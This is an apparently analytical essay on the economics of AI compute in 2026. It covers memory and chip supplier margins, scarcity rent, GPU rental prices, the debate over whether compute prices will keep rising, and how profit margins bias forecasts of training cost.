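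Nvidia can also earn a profit on the ordinary low-power memory that its systems use alongside the processors, in addition to the HBM on the accelerators. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, estimate that Nvidia sold this memory at a gross margin of about 75% in its GB300 systems. At that margin, every extra dollar Nvidia pays its supplier adds $4 to the buyer's bill. In the newer Vera Rubin systems, the memory comes in removable modules, which Nvidia can price separately. Nishball and colleagues think it could reasonably charge a 60% margin on them, so each extra dollar would add $2.50. If Nvidia pays about $10 per gigabyte, as they assume, its customers would pay about $25 at that margin.

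Higher memory prices also narrow the price advantage of chips whose designers take a lower margin. Google and Amazon, which design such chips, depend on the same three memory makers as Nvidia. Suppose a custom chip costs the same $6,400 to make as a B200 and sells at a 50% margin, for $12,800. If both designers add the extra $3,600 for memory to their prices, the custom chip becomes 28% more expensive and the B200 10%. The custom chip's price rises from 37% of the B200's to 42%.

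TSMC has raised its prices far less than the memory makers have. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that memory prices had gone up sixfold in a year, and argued that TSMC was making a strategic error by not raising its prices much when demand for its most advanced wafers was about to exceed capacity. If TSMC doubled the price of a wafer, a B200 would cost about $1,100 more to make, less than a third of the increase from doubling the price of HBM.

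### Contracts and customer finance

A large buyer can try to reduce its suppliers' profits by signing long contracts, paying for new factories or making the parts itself.

Nvidia relies on contracts to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that these commitments grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory agreements. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its production for 2027 and 2028. It says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029.

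These contracts secure supply, but they are unlikely to remove much of the suppliers' profit. SK Hynix told its shareholders that the terms reflect market conditions and ensure "stable profitability". A buyer has little bargaining power during a shortage. If memory prices fall before the contracts end, Nvidia's manufacturing cost could fall later than the market price, depending on how closely the contract price follows the market.

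According to Epoch, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines in them. A buyer who supplied the capital could fairly ask for a price that excludes a return on it. But SK Hynix had net cash of 98.7 trillion won at the end of September 2026, so it doesn't need its customers' money and can fund new lines itself or borrow without giving up its margin. The offers are better evidence of strong demand for memory than of a way to buy it near cost.

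### What a company would save by making its own chips

Suppose an AI company uses a million B200-class chips a year and wants its own factory for the logic dies. With 65 dies per wafer, 60% of them working and 80% of packages passing their test, it needs about 64,000 wafers a year. Buying those wafers from TSMC at $17,000 each would cost $1.1 billion a year, of which roughly $550 million would be TSMC's operating profit.

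That $550 million is the most the factory could save in a year, and only if the newcomer's costs matched TSMC's. It would be a 10% return on $5.5 billion of capital, so a factory that cost more would be a poor investment. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines cost about $270 million each, based on the 17 it sold for $4.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Twenty of them would take almost all of the $5.5 billion, leaving little for the building and other equipment.

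The newcomer would also have to match TSMC's yield. If only 40% of its dies worked, it would need 50% more wafers and lose half the saving. At a yield of 30%, it would need twice as many wafers and save nothing.

A company that buys B200s could save much more by designing its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, than by building its own logic factory. Nvidia's gross profit on each chip is about $28,600, whereas TSMC's operating profit on the dies is about $550. Designing chips also doesn't require a factory. An AI company would therefore need to justify its own logic factory mainly by getting more chips than TSMC will supply, or by having a cheaper way to make them, such as the fully automated production that some takeoff models assume.

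Memory offers a larger saving than logic dies. With HBM at $30 per gigabyte and the memory makers' costs unchanged, their profit on each chip would be about $5,300, or $5.3 billion a year for a million chips. That is nearly ten times the saving on logic dies and would be a 10% return on an investment of $53 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, the saving falls to $1.7 billion, and the most the company could sensibly invest falls to $17 billion.

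The company would have to commit the money without knowing which of those prices it would face. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so one begun in late 2026 would open at the end of 2028 at the earliest. It may also have to wait for equipment, since ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, which would give a new factory about two years of high prices. But SK Hynix has an interest in customers believing that. It is also planning much higher investment in 2027, and every factory that opens in the meantime reduces the profit the newcomer hopes to make.

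## Why prices can stay far above cost

A cheaper seller can pull prices down towards cost only if it has spare supply, and in late 2026 hardly anyone in the AI chip business had any. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that customers were using all the computing capacity Nvidia had supplied to cloud companies, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. When there are no spare chips, buyers bid against each other, and the price depends on what the chips are worth to them.

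Scarcity rent is the part of a price above cost that exists because supply cannot grow quickly enough to meet demand. China is an extreme case, because US export controls keep Nvidia's newest chips scarce there. IT之家 cites a Financial Times report that a B300 system was selling for 18.5 million yuan (about $2.8 million) in China in October, compared with about $600,000 internationally. The system costs the same to make wherever it is sold. Part of the extra $2.2 million presumably pays sellers for the risk of breaking the controls, but most of it is probably scarcity rent.

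### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a July 2026 essay that compute could become many times more expensive for everyone. His reasoning has four steps:

1. When supply is fixed, the buyers who can earn the most from compute set its price.
2. The supply of AI compute grows about threefold a year, and nobody can speed that up much.
3. The revenue that AI earns grows faster than that, so each chip earns more every year.
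4. The price of compute therefore rises.

A very profitable use of AI makes compute expensive only if it is also large compared with the supply of chips. Suppose the world has 100 chips and three uses for them, which earn $20, $6 and $2 per chip-hour. If the $20 use needs 30 chips and the $6 use needs 50, then 20 chips are left for the $2 use, and nobody has to pay more than $2 per chip-hour. If the $20 use grows to 60 chips, the $6 use takes the remaining 40 and the price rises to $6. The price reaches $20 only when the $20 use could fill all 100 chips by itself.

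Manufacturing cost plays no part in this example, because the chips already exist.

### How fast supply can grow

Patel gets his threefold growth by multiplying three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3.0.

He attributes the 1.4 to Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on the same area of silicon. Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts that trend at only 25% a year, which would lower the total to 2.7.

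The 1.2 fits what is known about ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that chipmakers own 250 to 300 of them. ASML makes about 70 a year, and he expects it to make 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, growth of roughly 20% a year. He leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, so capacity could grow somewhat faster.

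EUV lithography machines limit how much AI compute can be made, but the limit is high. By one estimate, the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems need about two million passes through an EUV machine. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt takes about three and a half machines running for a year. If all 700 machines made only AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

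The factor of 1.8 can't last, because the wafers that can be diverted from phones and computers to AI are running out. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of the wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process to rise from 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, a factor of only 1.4. Diverting the remaining 14% would add a further factor of just 1.16. Once there are no more wafers to divert, supply grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7, a year. AI chips will eventually move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, which could postpone the slowdown. Still, the shortage could get worse after 2027 even if demand grows more slowly than it does now.

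### Where tenfold revenue growth would come from

Each year, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold, while the leading AI developers' compute has tripled. Dwarkesh Patel expects Anthropic to end 2026 with revenue of $100 billion to $150 billion, so another tenfold increase the next year would bring it to about $1 trillion. He sees no deep reason why that must happen, but asks what would have to be true if it did.

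A developer's revenue can be broken down as follows:

revenue = compute × share used to serve customers × price of compute / (1 − developer's gross margin).

If revenue grows tenfold and compute threefold, the other terms together must contribute a factor of 3.3. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on serving its Fable model is probably above 80%, and that about half of OpenAI's compute spending goes to serving customers. The table starts from a margin of 80% and a serving share of 50%.

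| Developer's margin a year later | Share of compute serving customers | Required rise in the price of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 75% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 75% | 1.1 times |
| 94% | 50% | none |

Patel considers margins around 95% implausible. He also doubts that developers will devote most of their chips to serving customers, because they need compute to train the next model. If he is right on both points, a higher price of compute would have to account for much of the tenfold growth in revenue. But this conclusion depends heavily on ruling out moderate changes in both the margin and the share of compute serving customers. In the fourth row, with a 90% margin and three quarters of compute serving customers, revenue could grow tenfold with compute only 11% more expensive. If revenue grew fivefold, which would still be extraordinary,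 every figure in the last column would halve, and in the lower rows the price of compute could fall.

### An engineer on an H100

Patel's best-known figure comes from a thought experiment. Suppose a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, and that such an engineer costs $250,000 a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the H100 would be worth

$250,000 / 8,760 ≈ $28.50 an hour.

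A price of $28.50 an hour for an H100 is about twenty times the full cost of owning and running one, which is about $1.40 an hour. At that price, the owner would recover the $31,000 spent on the chip and its share of the server, network and storage in less than seven weeks. Patel says $28.50 is 15 times the spot price (the price for immediate, short-term use), which implies a spot price of about $1.90. It is closer to ten times the rental prices in November 2026.

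The estimate is low in one respect, because a human engineer works perhaps 2,000 hours for that salary, while a chip can run around the clock. One of Patel's readers made a similar point in the comments on the essay.

A more serious criticism from another reader is that the $250,000 measures what the work is worth, and the price can be far lower. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty person than it costs. If several developers offered the same AI engineer, they would undercut one another's prices, and customers would keep most of the benefit.

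With a fixed number of chips, though, developers can't keep undercutting each other for long. If the price of an AI engineer fell well below its value, more customers would want one than the chips could serve. Developers would then bid for more chips, raising the price of compute until serving the last customer cost as much as that customer was willing to pay. The price of compute therefore depends on the value of an AI engineer to that last customer, which may be much less than $250,000.

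### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices fell for two years, then rose through most of 2026. By May, one-year H100 contracts cost 40% more than at their October 2025 low, according to Nishball and colleagues. Patel reported in July that spot prices had risen by more than 40% since February.

Patel also described a deal in which Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, a mix of GB200s and GB300s. That is about $8,200 per GPU each month, or $11.20 an hour, roughly twice the spot price. Nvidia puts the hourly cost of a GB300 at $2.65, so SpaceX would be getting more than four times that. Patel says AI developers can't use most of what is on the spot market because they need large clusters and enough security to protect their models and their customers' data.

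By November, customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate, Kress said, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). B300 rental prices had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction. An index from the start-up Liquid Compute, reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, shows a similar increase. The B300 price rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 in late November.

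The latest figures disagree about the level of prices.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Price per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 | Completed deals |
| H100 | Mid-October | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| H100 | 28 November | $2.95 | Implied price |
| H200 | 28 November | $6.88 | Implied price |
| B300 | 28 November | $10.85 | Implied price |
| B300 | Late November | $7.19 | Liquid Compute index |

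The direction of change is more reliable than any single price. Two measures of the same chip in the same week differ by 29%, and two measures of the B300 differ by 51%. S&P Global Energy, which is starting to publish daily prices for four Nvidia chips, says differences in provider, type of service and contract make prices hard to compare. The October figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The implied prices are also from EconoTimes, which doesn't name the index behind them.

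The H200 shows how little rental prices depend on manufacturing cost. It does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has about 60 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory adds around $900 to the cost of the chip, or 2 cents an hour over five years. The H200 rents for $3.93 an hour more. The exact gap depends on an index that EconoTimes doesn't name, but in a16z's data, too, H200 prices rose 160% from January to October, far more than the H100's 35%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year, Asianet Newsable reports.

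None of these increases is close to 15-fold, and people who sign long contracts don't seem to expect one that large. If they did, owners would charge more for a five-year lease than for a one-year lease, since they would be giving up years of rising prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a server of eight H100s on a five-year lease. That is about $2.20 per GPU-hour, 3.4% less than a one-year quote from the same month. These are two quotes from one country, and the five-year deal hadn't closed, but Shanghai Metals Market describes lower prices for longer leases as the usual pattern.

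### How long a bottleneck lasts

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that no supply bottleneck lasts more than "two, three years". He argued that suppliers can build more of anything they already know how to make, including lithography machines, once they are convinced that customers will want it. His example is TSMC's advanced packaging, which stopped being the main limit after the industry spent two years repeatedly doubling capacity.

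Dylan Patel thinks lithography will be much harder to expand than packaging. ASML's machine has four main parts, built in California, Connecticut and Europe, each with its own complex supply chain. None of these suppliers has tried to expand very quickly. They remember earlier booms that ended in busts, and they don't believe forecasts of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. So they aren't yet convinced, as Huang himself says suppliers must be. Huang also has a commercial interest in saying that supply can expand, because Nvidia's investors and customers want to hear that the company can keep growing.

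Prices could stay high even if Huang is right that no single bottleneck lasts more than three years, because a new one may appear as each old one clears. Packaging was the limit for a while, then power and data centres, and then memory. Dylan Patel expects lithography machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. A succession of short bottlenecks could keep compute scarce for a decade.

Two or three years is also more than enough time for an owner of chips to recover their cost. At $11.20 an hour, a GB200 earns back in less than a year the roughly $80,000 spent on it, its server and its share of the building. Nvidia expects the shortage to continue for now. MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries* reports that in August the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year and said it was limited by supply. Without that limit, it could probably have doubled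 its revenue.

Huang also answers that Blackwell is 30 to 50 times as efficient as Hopper, and better software adds to that. Nishball and colleagues found that three software techniques together raised a B300's output on one model from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second.

Getting more tokens from each chip lowers the price of tokens, but not necessarily the price of chips. Kress said token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. At 40% of the old price, a chip has to produce two and a half times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and it becomes more valuable if it produces more than that. Dylan Patel argues that this has already happened to the H100. It can serve GPT-5.4 faster than it could serve GPT-4, and customers will pay for far more of the newer model's work.

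Efficiency does weaken one of Dwarkesh Patel's predictions, which is that expensive compute will price out cheap uses such as short AI-generated videos. A reader replied that the compute needed for any fixed level of quality is falling faster than the price of compute is rising. The evidence from 2026 supports the reader, since tokens got cheaper while chips got more expensive to rent. (Part of the fall in token prices may reflect customers switching to cheaper models.)

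### Cheap open-weight models

Several readers objected that Chinese companies give away models nearly as good as the best American ones, so no developer can charge enough to pay very high prices for compute. Kimi K2.6, one of these open-weight models, cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens in spring 2026. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus.

Expensive compute raises the cost of running both proprietary and open-weight models, because they use the same chips. Dwarkesh Patel argues that high compute prices also favour the better model through the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two products makes the better one relatively cheaper.

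Suppose two models each need one chip-hour for a task. The better model's developer charges $4 on top of compute, and the other developer charges $1. If compute costs $2 an hour, the task costs $6 with the better model and $3 with the other, so the better model costs twice as much. If compute costs $20 an hour, the task costs $24 or $21, and the better model costs only 14% more.

This reverses if the weaker model needs less compute. If it can do the task in half an hour with compute at $20 an hour, the task costs $11, which is $13 less than with the stronger model. If it needs two hours because it makes more mistakes, the task costs $41 and customers won't choose it. Which model is cheaper depends on the task. One reader pointed out that ten copies of the best model can solve some problems that a thousand copies of a cheap one can't.

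Which model wins doesn't matter much for the price of chips, though. Open-weight models can reduce developers' margins, but they also give cloud companies more to run, and Nishball and colleagues count them as a source of additional demand for compute. The objection is therefore much stronger against high profits for AI developers than against high prices for compute.

### Millions of AI engineers

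A salary of $250,000 reflects how few engineers there are. If AI added ten million more, each extra one would presumably do less valuable work.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the value would fall very far. Economists call the idea of a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy. Most of them think skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and invent more. Patel admits that an increase this large and sudden might be different.

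His readers gave two good reasons why AI workers would differ from immigrants. Immigrants spend their wages, which creates work for others, whereas AI workers don't. And people take years to move and retrain, while a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a chip to run the copy on. A third reader argued that work in the physical world would slow AI's impact. A model might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials would still take years. The same reader suggested the value of an H100 could fall from $250,000 a year to $50,000 once AI had taken over coding.

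Even $50,000 a year is $5.70 an hour, about twice what an H100 rented for in November and four times its full cost. For the price to return to cost, the value of the marginal AI engineer would have to fall by a factor of 20. If each tripling of supply halved that value, this would take more than four triplings, or over four years at the current growth rate and longer if growth slows. The halving is illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly the value of AI labour falls as supply grows. But the readers' objections weaken the factor of 15 more than they weaken the general claim that the price of compute can stay well above cost.

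### If spending slows

Demand for compute could weaken even if the technology keeps improving. Asianet Newsable reports that AI-related shares fell sharply in October 2026 as investors doubted that indebted data-centre companies would earn enough. Around the same time, Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs.

Demand is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI has made or planned commitments for about 30 gigawatts of compute, and Anthropic for roughly half as much, according to MBI Deep Dives. If either earned much less than it expected, a lot of capacity could return to the market. Long contracts would protect the clouds' income but not the market price, because a developer that has to pay for chips it doesn't need will sublet them cheaply, as start-ups did in the H100 glut of 2024.

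A small version of this may have happened in November, when the US government announced new restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Asian data centres that had planned to serve Chinese customers started looking for American customers instead, and the B300's rental price ended the month about 7% lower. According to The Business Times, Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, attributes the fall to this extra supply. He also says prices had started falling in October, before the announcement, so the restrictions can't be the whole explanation. In the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes, the B300 fell by 5.7% while the H200 rose by 14.7%, which doesn't look like a general slump.

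### Who collects the scarcity rent

Nishball and colleagues measure the economic rent available on Vera Rubin, the newest generation, by comparing two hourly prices. The lower is what a cloud company needs to charge to earn its usual return of 15.6% a year. The higher is the price at which Vera Rubin would give customers the same peak speed per dollar as GB300s.

| Price per Rubin chip-hour | Result |
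|---|---|
| $4.92 | The cloud earns its usual return, and the customer keeps the rest of the benefit |
| $8.00 | The cloud earns about 38% a year |
| $12.25 | The customer is no better off than with a GB300 |

Nvidia, the cloud and the AI developer can divide the $7.33 between the lowest and highest prices. If Nvidia raised its server prices by 40%, the cloud would need to raise its lowest price by at most 40%, to $6.89, which would still be far below the highest price of $12.25.

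In May 2026 Nvidia was charging little extra for large improvements in performance. A Rubin system cost $38.10 per watt, compared with $37.40 for a GB300 system, although performance per watt had more than doubled. Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia wanted to avoid attracting competition regulators' attention or pushing customers towards other chips. TSMC was also charging less than it could, as it has long preferred steady relationships to the highest possible price. Nvidia has since raised its prices, largely because memory costs more.

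ASML may be giving up the most by charging less than it could. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs around $50 billion. According to Dylan Patel, ASML has never raised the price of a machine by more than the machine improved.

Memory makers, whose price increases drove up Nvidia's costs, have been less restrained. Clouds raised rental prices where their contracts allowed, but many contracts didn't. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that specialises in GPUs, has rented out more than 98% of its compute for terms of over three years, so it can charge the new prices only on new capacity. Its customers keep the scarcity rent on the older capacity. Dylan Patel has seen AI developers sign two- to three-year H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, and a competitor that locked in $2 an hour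 earlier has a cost advantage until its contract ends.

AI developers have collected a large part of the economic rent themselves. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the first months of 2026.

If Nvidia cut its margin while the number of chips stayed the same, rent would shift to cloud providers and customers would pay the same price. Selling the B200 at manufacturing cost, for example, would save a provider about $28,600 per chip. Each dollar of equipment costs its owner 24 cents a year, so the saving comes to 78 cents an hour. The provider would keep it, because customers would still bid just as much for the chips. Lower chip prices reach customers only when they lead to more chips, which they can't do during a shortage of wafers and memory.

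### What would bring prices back towards cost

The price of a unit of compute changes each year by

growth in spending on compute / growth in supply.

While supply triples each year, spending must also triple to keep the price steady. If spending only doubled, the price would fall by a third each year, and an H100's price would drop from $2.95 an hour to its full cost of $1.40 in less than two years. If supply grew only 1.7 times a year, the same doubling of spending would raise the price by nearly 20% a year. Prices could therefore fall back towards cost fairly quickly if demand grew more slowly than expected before 2028, but after that, a return to cost might also require new factories.

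High prices make it worthwhile to build more factories and lithography machines, and to get the same work out of smaller models. Dwarkesh Patel brings up a famous warning against ignoring such responses. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a group of metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, and lost. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds much more slowly and buyers have fewer substitutes. He also notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

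He doesn't expect the shortage to be permanent. His argument applies while compute only triples each year. He writes that robots will eventually be able to turn sand and copper into computers, and that the price of compute should then fall closer to the cost of raw materials and tools. That would be well below the $6,400 Nvidia now pays for a B200, since over 40% of that is its suppliers' profit.

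## What the floor changes in forecasts of training cost

Most people who forecast training costs work from the prices that buyers pay for chips, so their forecasts include whatever profit margin those prices contain. The calculation rests on one identity:

training cost = FLOP needed / FLOP per dollar.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year and FLOP per dollar about 1.4-fold. The company's spending on compute would then have to grow about 2.4-fold a year (3.4 / 1.4).

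A forecast of training cost in 2030 depends heavily on whether a lower margin or a better chip raised FLOP per dollar, although this year's bill is the same either way.

### Level and slope

Suppose better technology multiplies the computation that a dollar of manufacturing buys by *g* each year. If the margin is *m*₀ today and *m*ₜ in *t* years, then

FLOP per dollar in year *t* = FLOP per dollar today × *g*ᵗ × (1 − *m*ₜ) / (1 − *m*₀).

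The slope of the trend is *g*, and the last fraction determines its level. A margin cut raises the level once but does not change the slope.

With only a few years of data, a one-time change in FLOP per dollar is easy to mistake for a lasting growth rate. If the 6% annual growth that Epoch AI found up to mid-2024 continued for five years, FLOP per dollar would rise by a third. If the yearly doubling that followed continued for five years instead, it would rise 32-fold. Cost estimates for the same training run based on these two rates would differ by a factor of 24.

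Margins had little to do with either rate. The doubling came from the switch to Blackwell, which buyers can make only once. The slow growth before the switch was partly due to the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules and sold in China. The H20 gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and by the second quarter of 2024 it made up a tenth of the spending. Without it, growth over those five quarters would have been about 12% a year instead of 5%.

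The next jump in average performance per dollar could come from accounting, because Epoch counts Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 at procurement cost instead of a selling price. If those two chips went from 5% of spending to 30%, the average would rise by about a third even if no chip had improved.

### What rising margins hid

Margins can also go up, and then a trend in prices understates technical progress. If Nvidia's gross margin rose from 59%, roughly its level in 2016, to 75%, its prices rose by a factor of

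(1 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 1.6

at equal manufacturing cost. Epoch compares the P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years. If the higher margin hid another factor of 1.6, the gain at constant margins was about 60-fold, or 58% a year.

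If margins stopped rising, FLOP per dollar would grow at 58% a year, and after five years a training run would cost about a quarter less than the 49% trend implies. A forecaster can therefore accept the higher rate without predicting a price cut.

But 59% and 75% are margins for the whole company, and Nvidia in 2016 mainly made graphics cards for games. A change in what it sells can raise the average margin without any price going up. If it had always earned 50% on graphics cards and 77% on data-centre chips, its average margin would be 59% with a third of its sales in data-centre chips, and about 75% with more than nine tenths, as now. The price per FLOP of AI chips would then have fallen as fast as their manufacturing cost per FLOP. The data-centre share in 2016 was well below a third, so the change in mix probably explains part of the rise and higher margins the rest. The rate of progress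 at constant margins would then be between 49% and 58% a year.

Older price trends are also harder to interpret because they combine sellers with very different margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* uses 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. AMD made an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it had almost no room to cut prices without making a loss. A trend line through the cheapest cards is much closer to cost than one through Nvidia's data-centre chips.

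### Cotra's price path

The best-known long-range forecast of training cost is Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, which estimates when someone could afford to train a model capable of transforming the economy. Cotra estimated the FLOP needed from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, and then forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress (the fall in the FLOP needed for a given result).

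In her model, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and levels off by 2100 after about a millionfold improvement. She starts from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and sets a ceiling of 10²⁴. The B200 in the earlier worked example delivers about three times as many FLOP per dollar as her starting value, even with the cost of its server, network and building included.

Cotra uses prices but lets them move towards manufacturing cost. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the factors behind a 144-fold gain that Cotra thought possible in about 20 years.

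| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 |
| Research costs spread over more years of sales | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over a longer useful life | 2 |
| Economies of scale and specialisation | 2 |

The gains in the top two rows multiply to 18 and depend on better chips. The other three multiply to 8 and come mostly from a maturing industry, in which designs change slowly, each chip stays useful for longer and competition pushes prices down. Together, the five amount to 28% a year for 20 years, but better chips alone would give only 16%. Extending the 28% beyond those 20 years would count the one-off gains again, though her ceiling limits that error.

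Today's figures suggest that the third row is too generous unless profits also fall. Nvidia spends about $2,000 on development for each $35,000 B200, so halving that spending would lower the price by about 3%. To halve the price, Nvidia would have to give up profit, which the list doesn't include as a separate row.

Over a long enough period, disagreement about how fast prices fall matters more than any margin. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked for the lowest price of a given computing speed on a widely used processor. The median answers of the superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) imply that prices halve every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. After five years the forecast prices differ by a factor of 1.7, much less than the factor of four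 by which removing a 75% margin would cut a chip's price. The difference reaches a factor of four after 13 years and about 15 by 2050.

In Cotra's framework, profit margins hardly move the date at which a transformative model becomes affordable. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the FLOP needed span more than 20 orders of magnitude, while a factor of four is little more than half an order of magnitude. Other inputs also grow much faster than FLOP per dollar. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that she forecast hardware prices and spending fairly accurately but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute, which combines all three, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Removing Nvidia's profit would make a data centre at most about 1.5 times cheaper, which equals four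 months of growth at her forecast rate and two months at the actual rate.

### What a TPU cost Google

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Its method starts from the earliest known purchase price of a GPU, multiplies it by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, and charges each run for the value its hardware loses during training. Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million by this method, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

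Google's TPUs had no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for each generation. For the TPU v4, they estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and a price of $12,119 for an equivalent GPU. They considered the first too low because it omits research and the cost of working with Broadcom, and the second too high because it includes a GPU seller's mark-up, so they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Their data therefore lists TPUs at a value between manufacturing cost and equivalent GPU price, but lists GPUs at their full price.

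Whether TPUs are valued at manufacturing cost or at the GPU-equivalent price determines which model was the most expensive of its time, Gemini Ultra or GPT-4. Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs, cost about $30 million on the middle estimate. If all its chips were TPU v4s, the total was about $14 million using manufacturing cost and $67 million using the GPU-equivalent price. GPT-4 cost $40 million, which is between those two figures.

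It may also affect the growth rate. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew about 2.9-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, a growth rate of 2.4 leads to a run of about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, and a rate of 2.9 leads to $2.3 billion. (Leaving out TPUs also removes nearly half of the 41 models, so the way Cottier and colleagues priced the chips can't explain the whole difference with certainty.)

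The method assumes steady margins in two places. To estimate what older TPUs cost to make, Cottier and colleagues adjust the H100's manufacturing cost for performance and project it back in time using a trend in prices. This works only if prices and costs moved together. They also depreciate hardware at the rate of that trend, about 28% a year. A sudden fall in margins would make hardware lose value faster, because nobody would pay the old price for a used chip if new ones cost half as much. A three-month run normally uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. If a cut in margins also halved prices during those three months, the loss would be 54%, and the run's hardware cost would look almost seven times as high even though compute had become cheaper. The companies that bought just before the price cut would bear that loss.

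### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one H100. He expects the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or by a factor of 1.35 a year.

These amounts are what each owner pays, so they are prices for companies that buy from Nvidia and closer to costs for companies that design their own chips. In 2024 Google spent about $22,000 per H100-equivalent and Microsoft $39,000, a gap Dean attributes to Google's TPUs. For 2025 he projected $20,000 and $23,000, so he expected Nvidia's new generation to close most of the gap in a year. Epoch's later data suggest it didn't, at least for the chips alone, since the TPU v6e still gave 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar at the end of 2025.

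Dean's forecast allows for lower margins, but he doesn't specify how low. He expects growth in spending to slow as in-house chip designs become more competitive. In his projection, the leading AI company spends about $90 billion on 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, or 6 million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each, excluding the cost of designing the chips.

An error about margins would have a limited effect on his compute figures, because he doesn't derive them from a budget. He multiplies 1.35 (more computation per area of chip) by 1.65 (more chips, limited by packaging and memory) and gets growth of about 2.25-fold a year in the world's stock of AI compute. If Nvidia halved its prices, his dollar figures would be too high, but the factories could still make only as many chips as before.

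### The dispute over scaling after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) derives compute from a budget, pricing whole training systems at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per GB200. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast, so two years of progress doubled the computation per dollar, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. The total compute of a training system grows much faster than that because companies spend more on each one. If the pace continues, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, up from $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become far more capable by then.

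When spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

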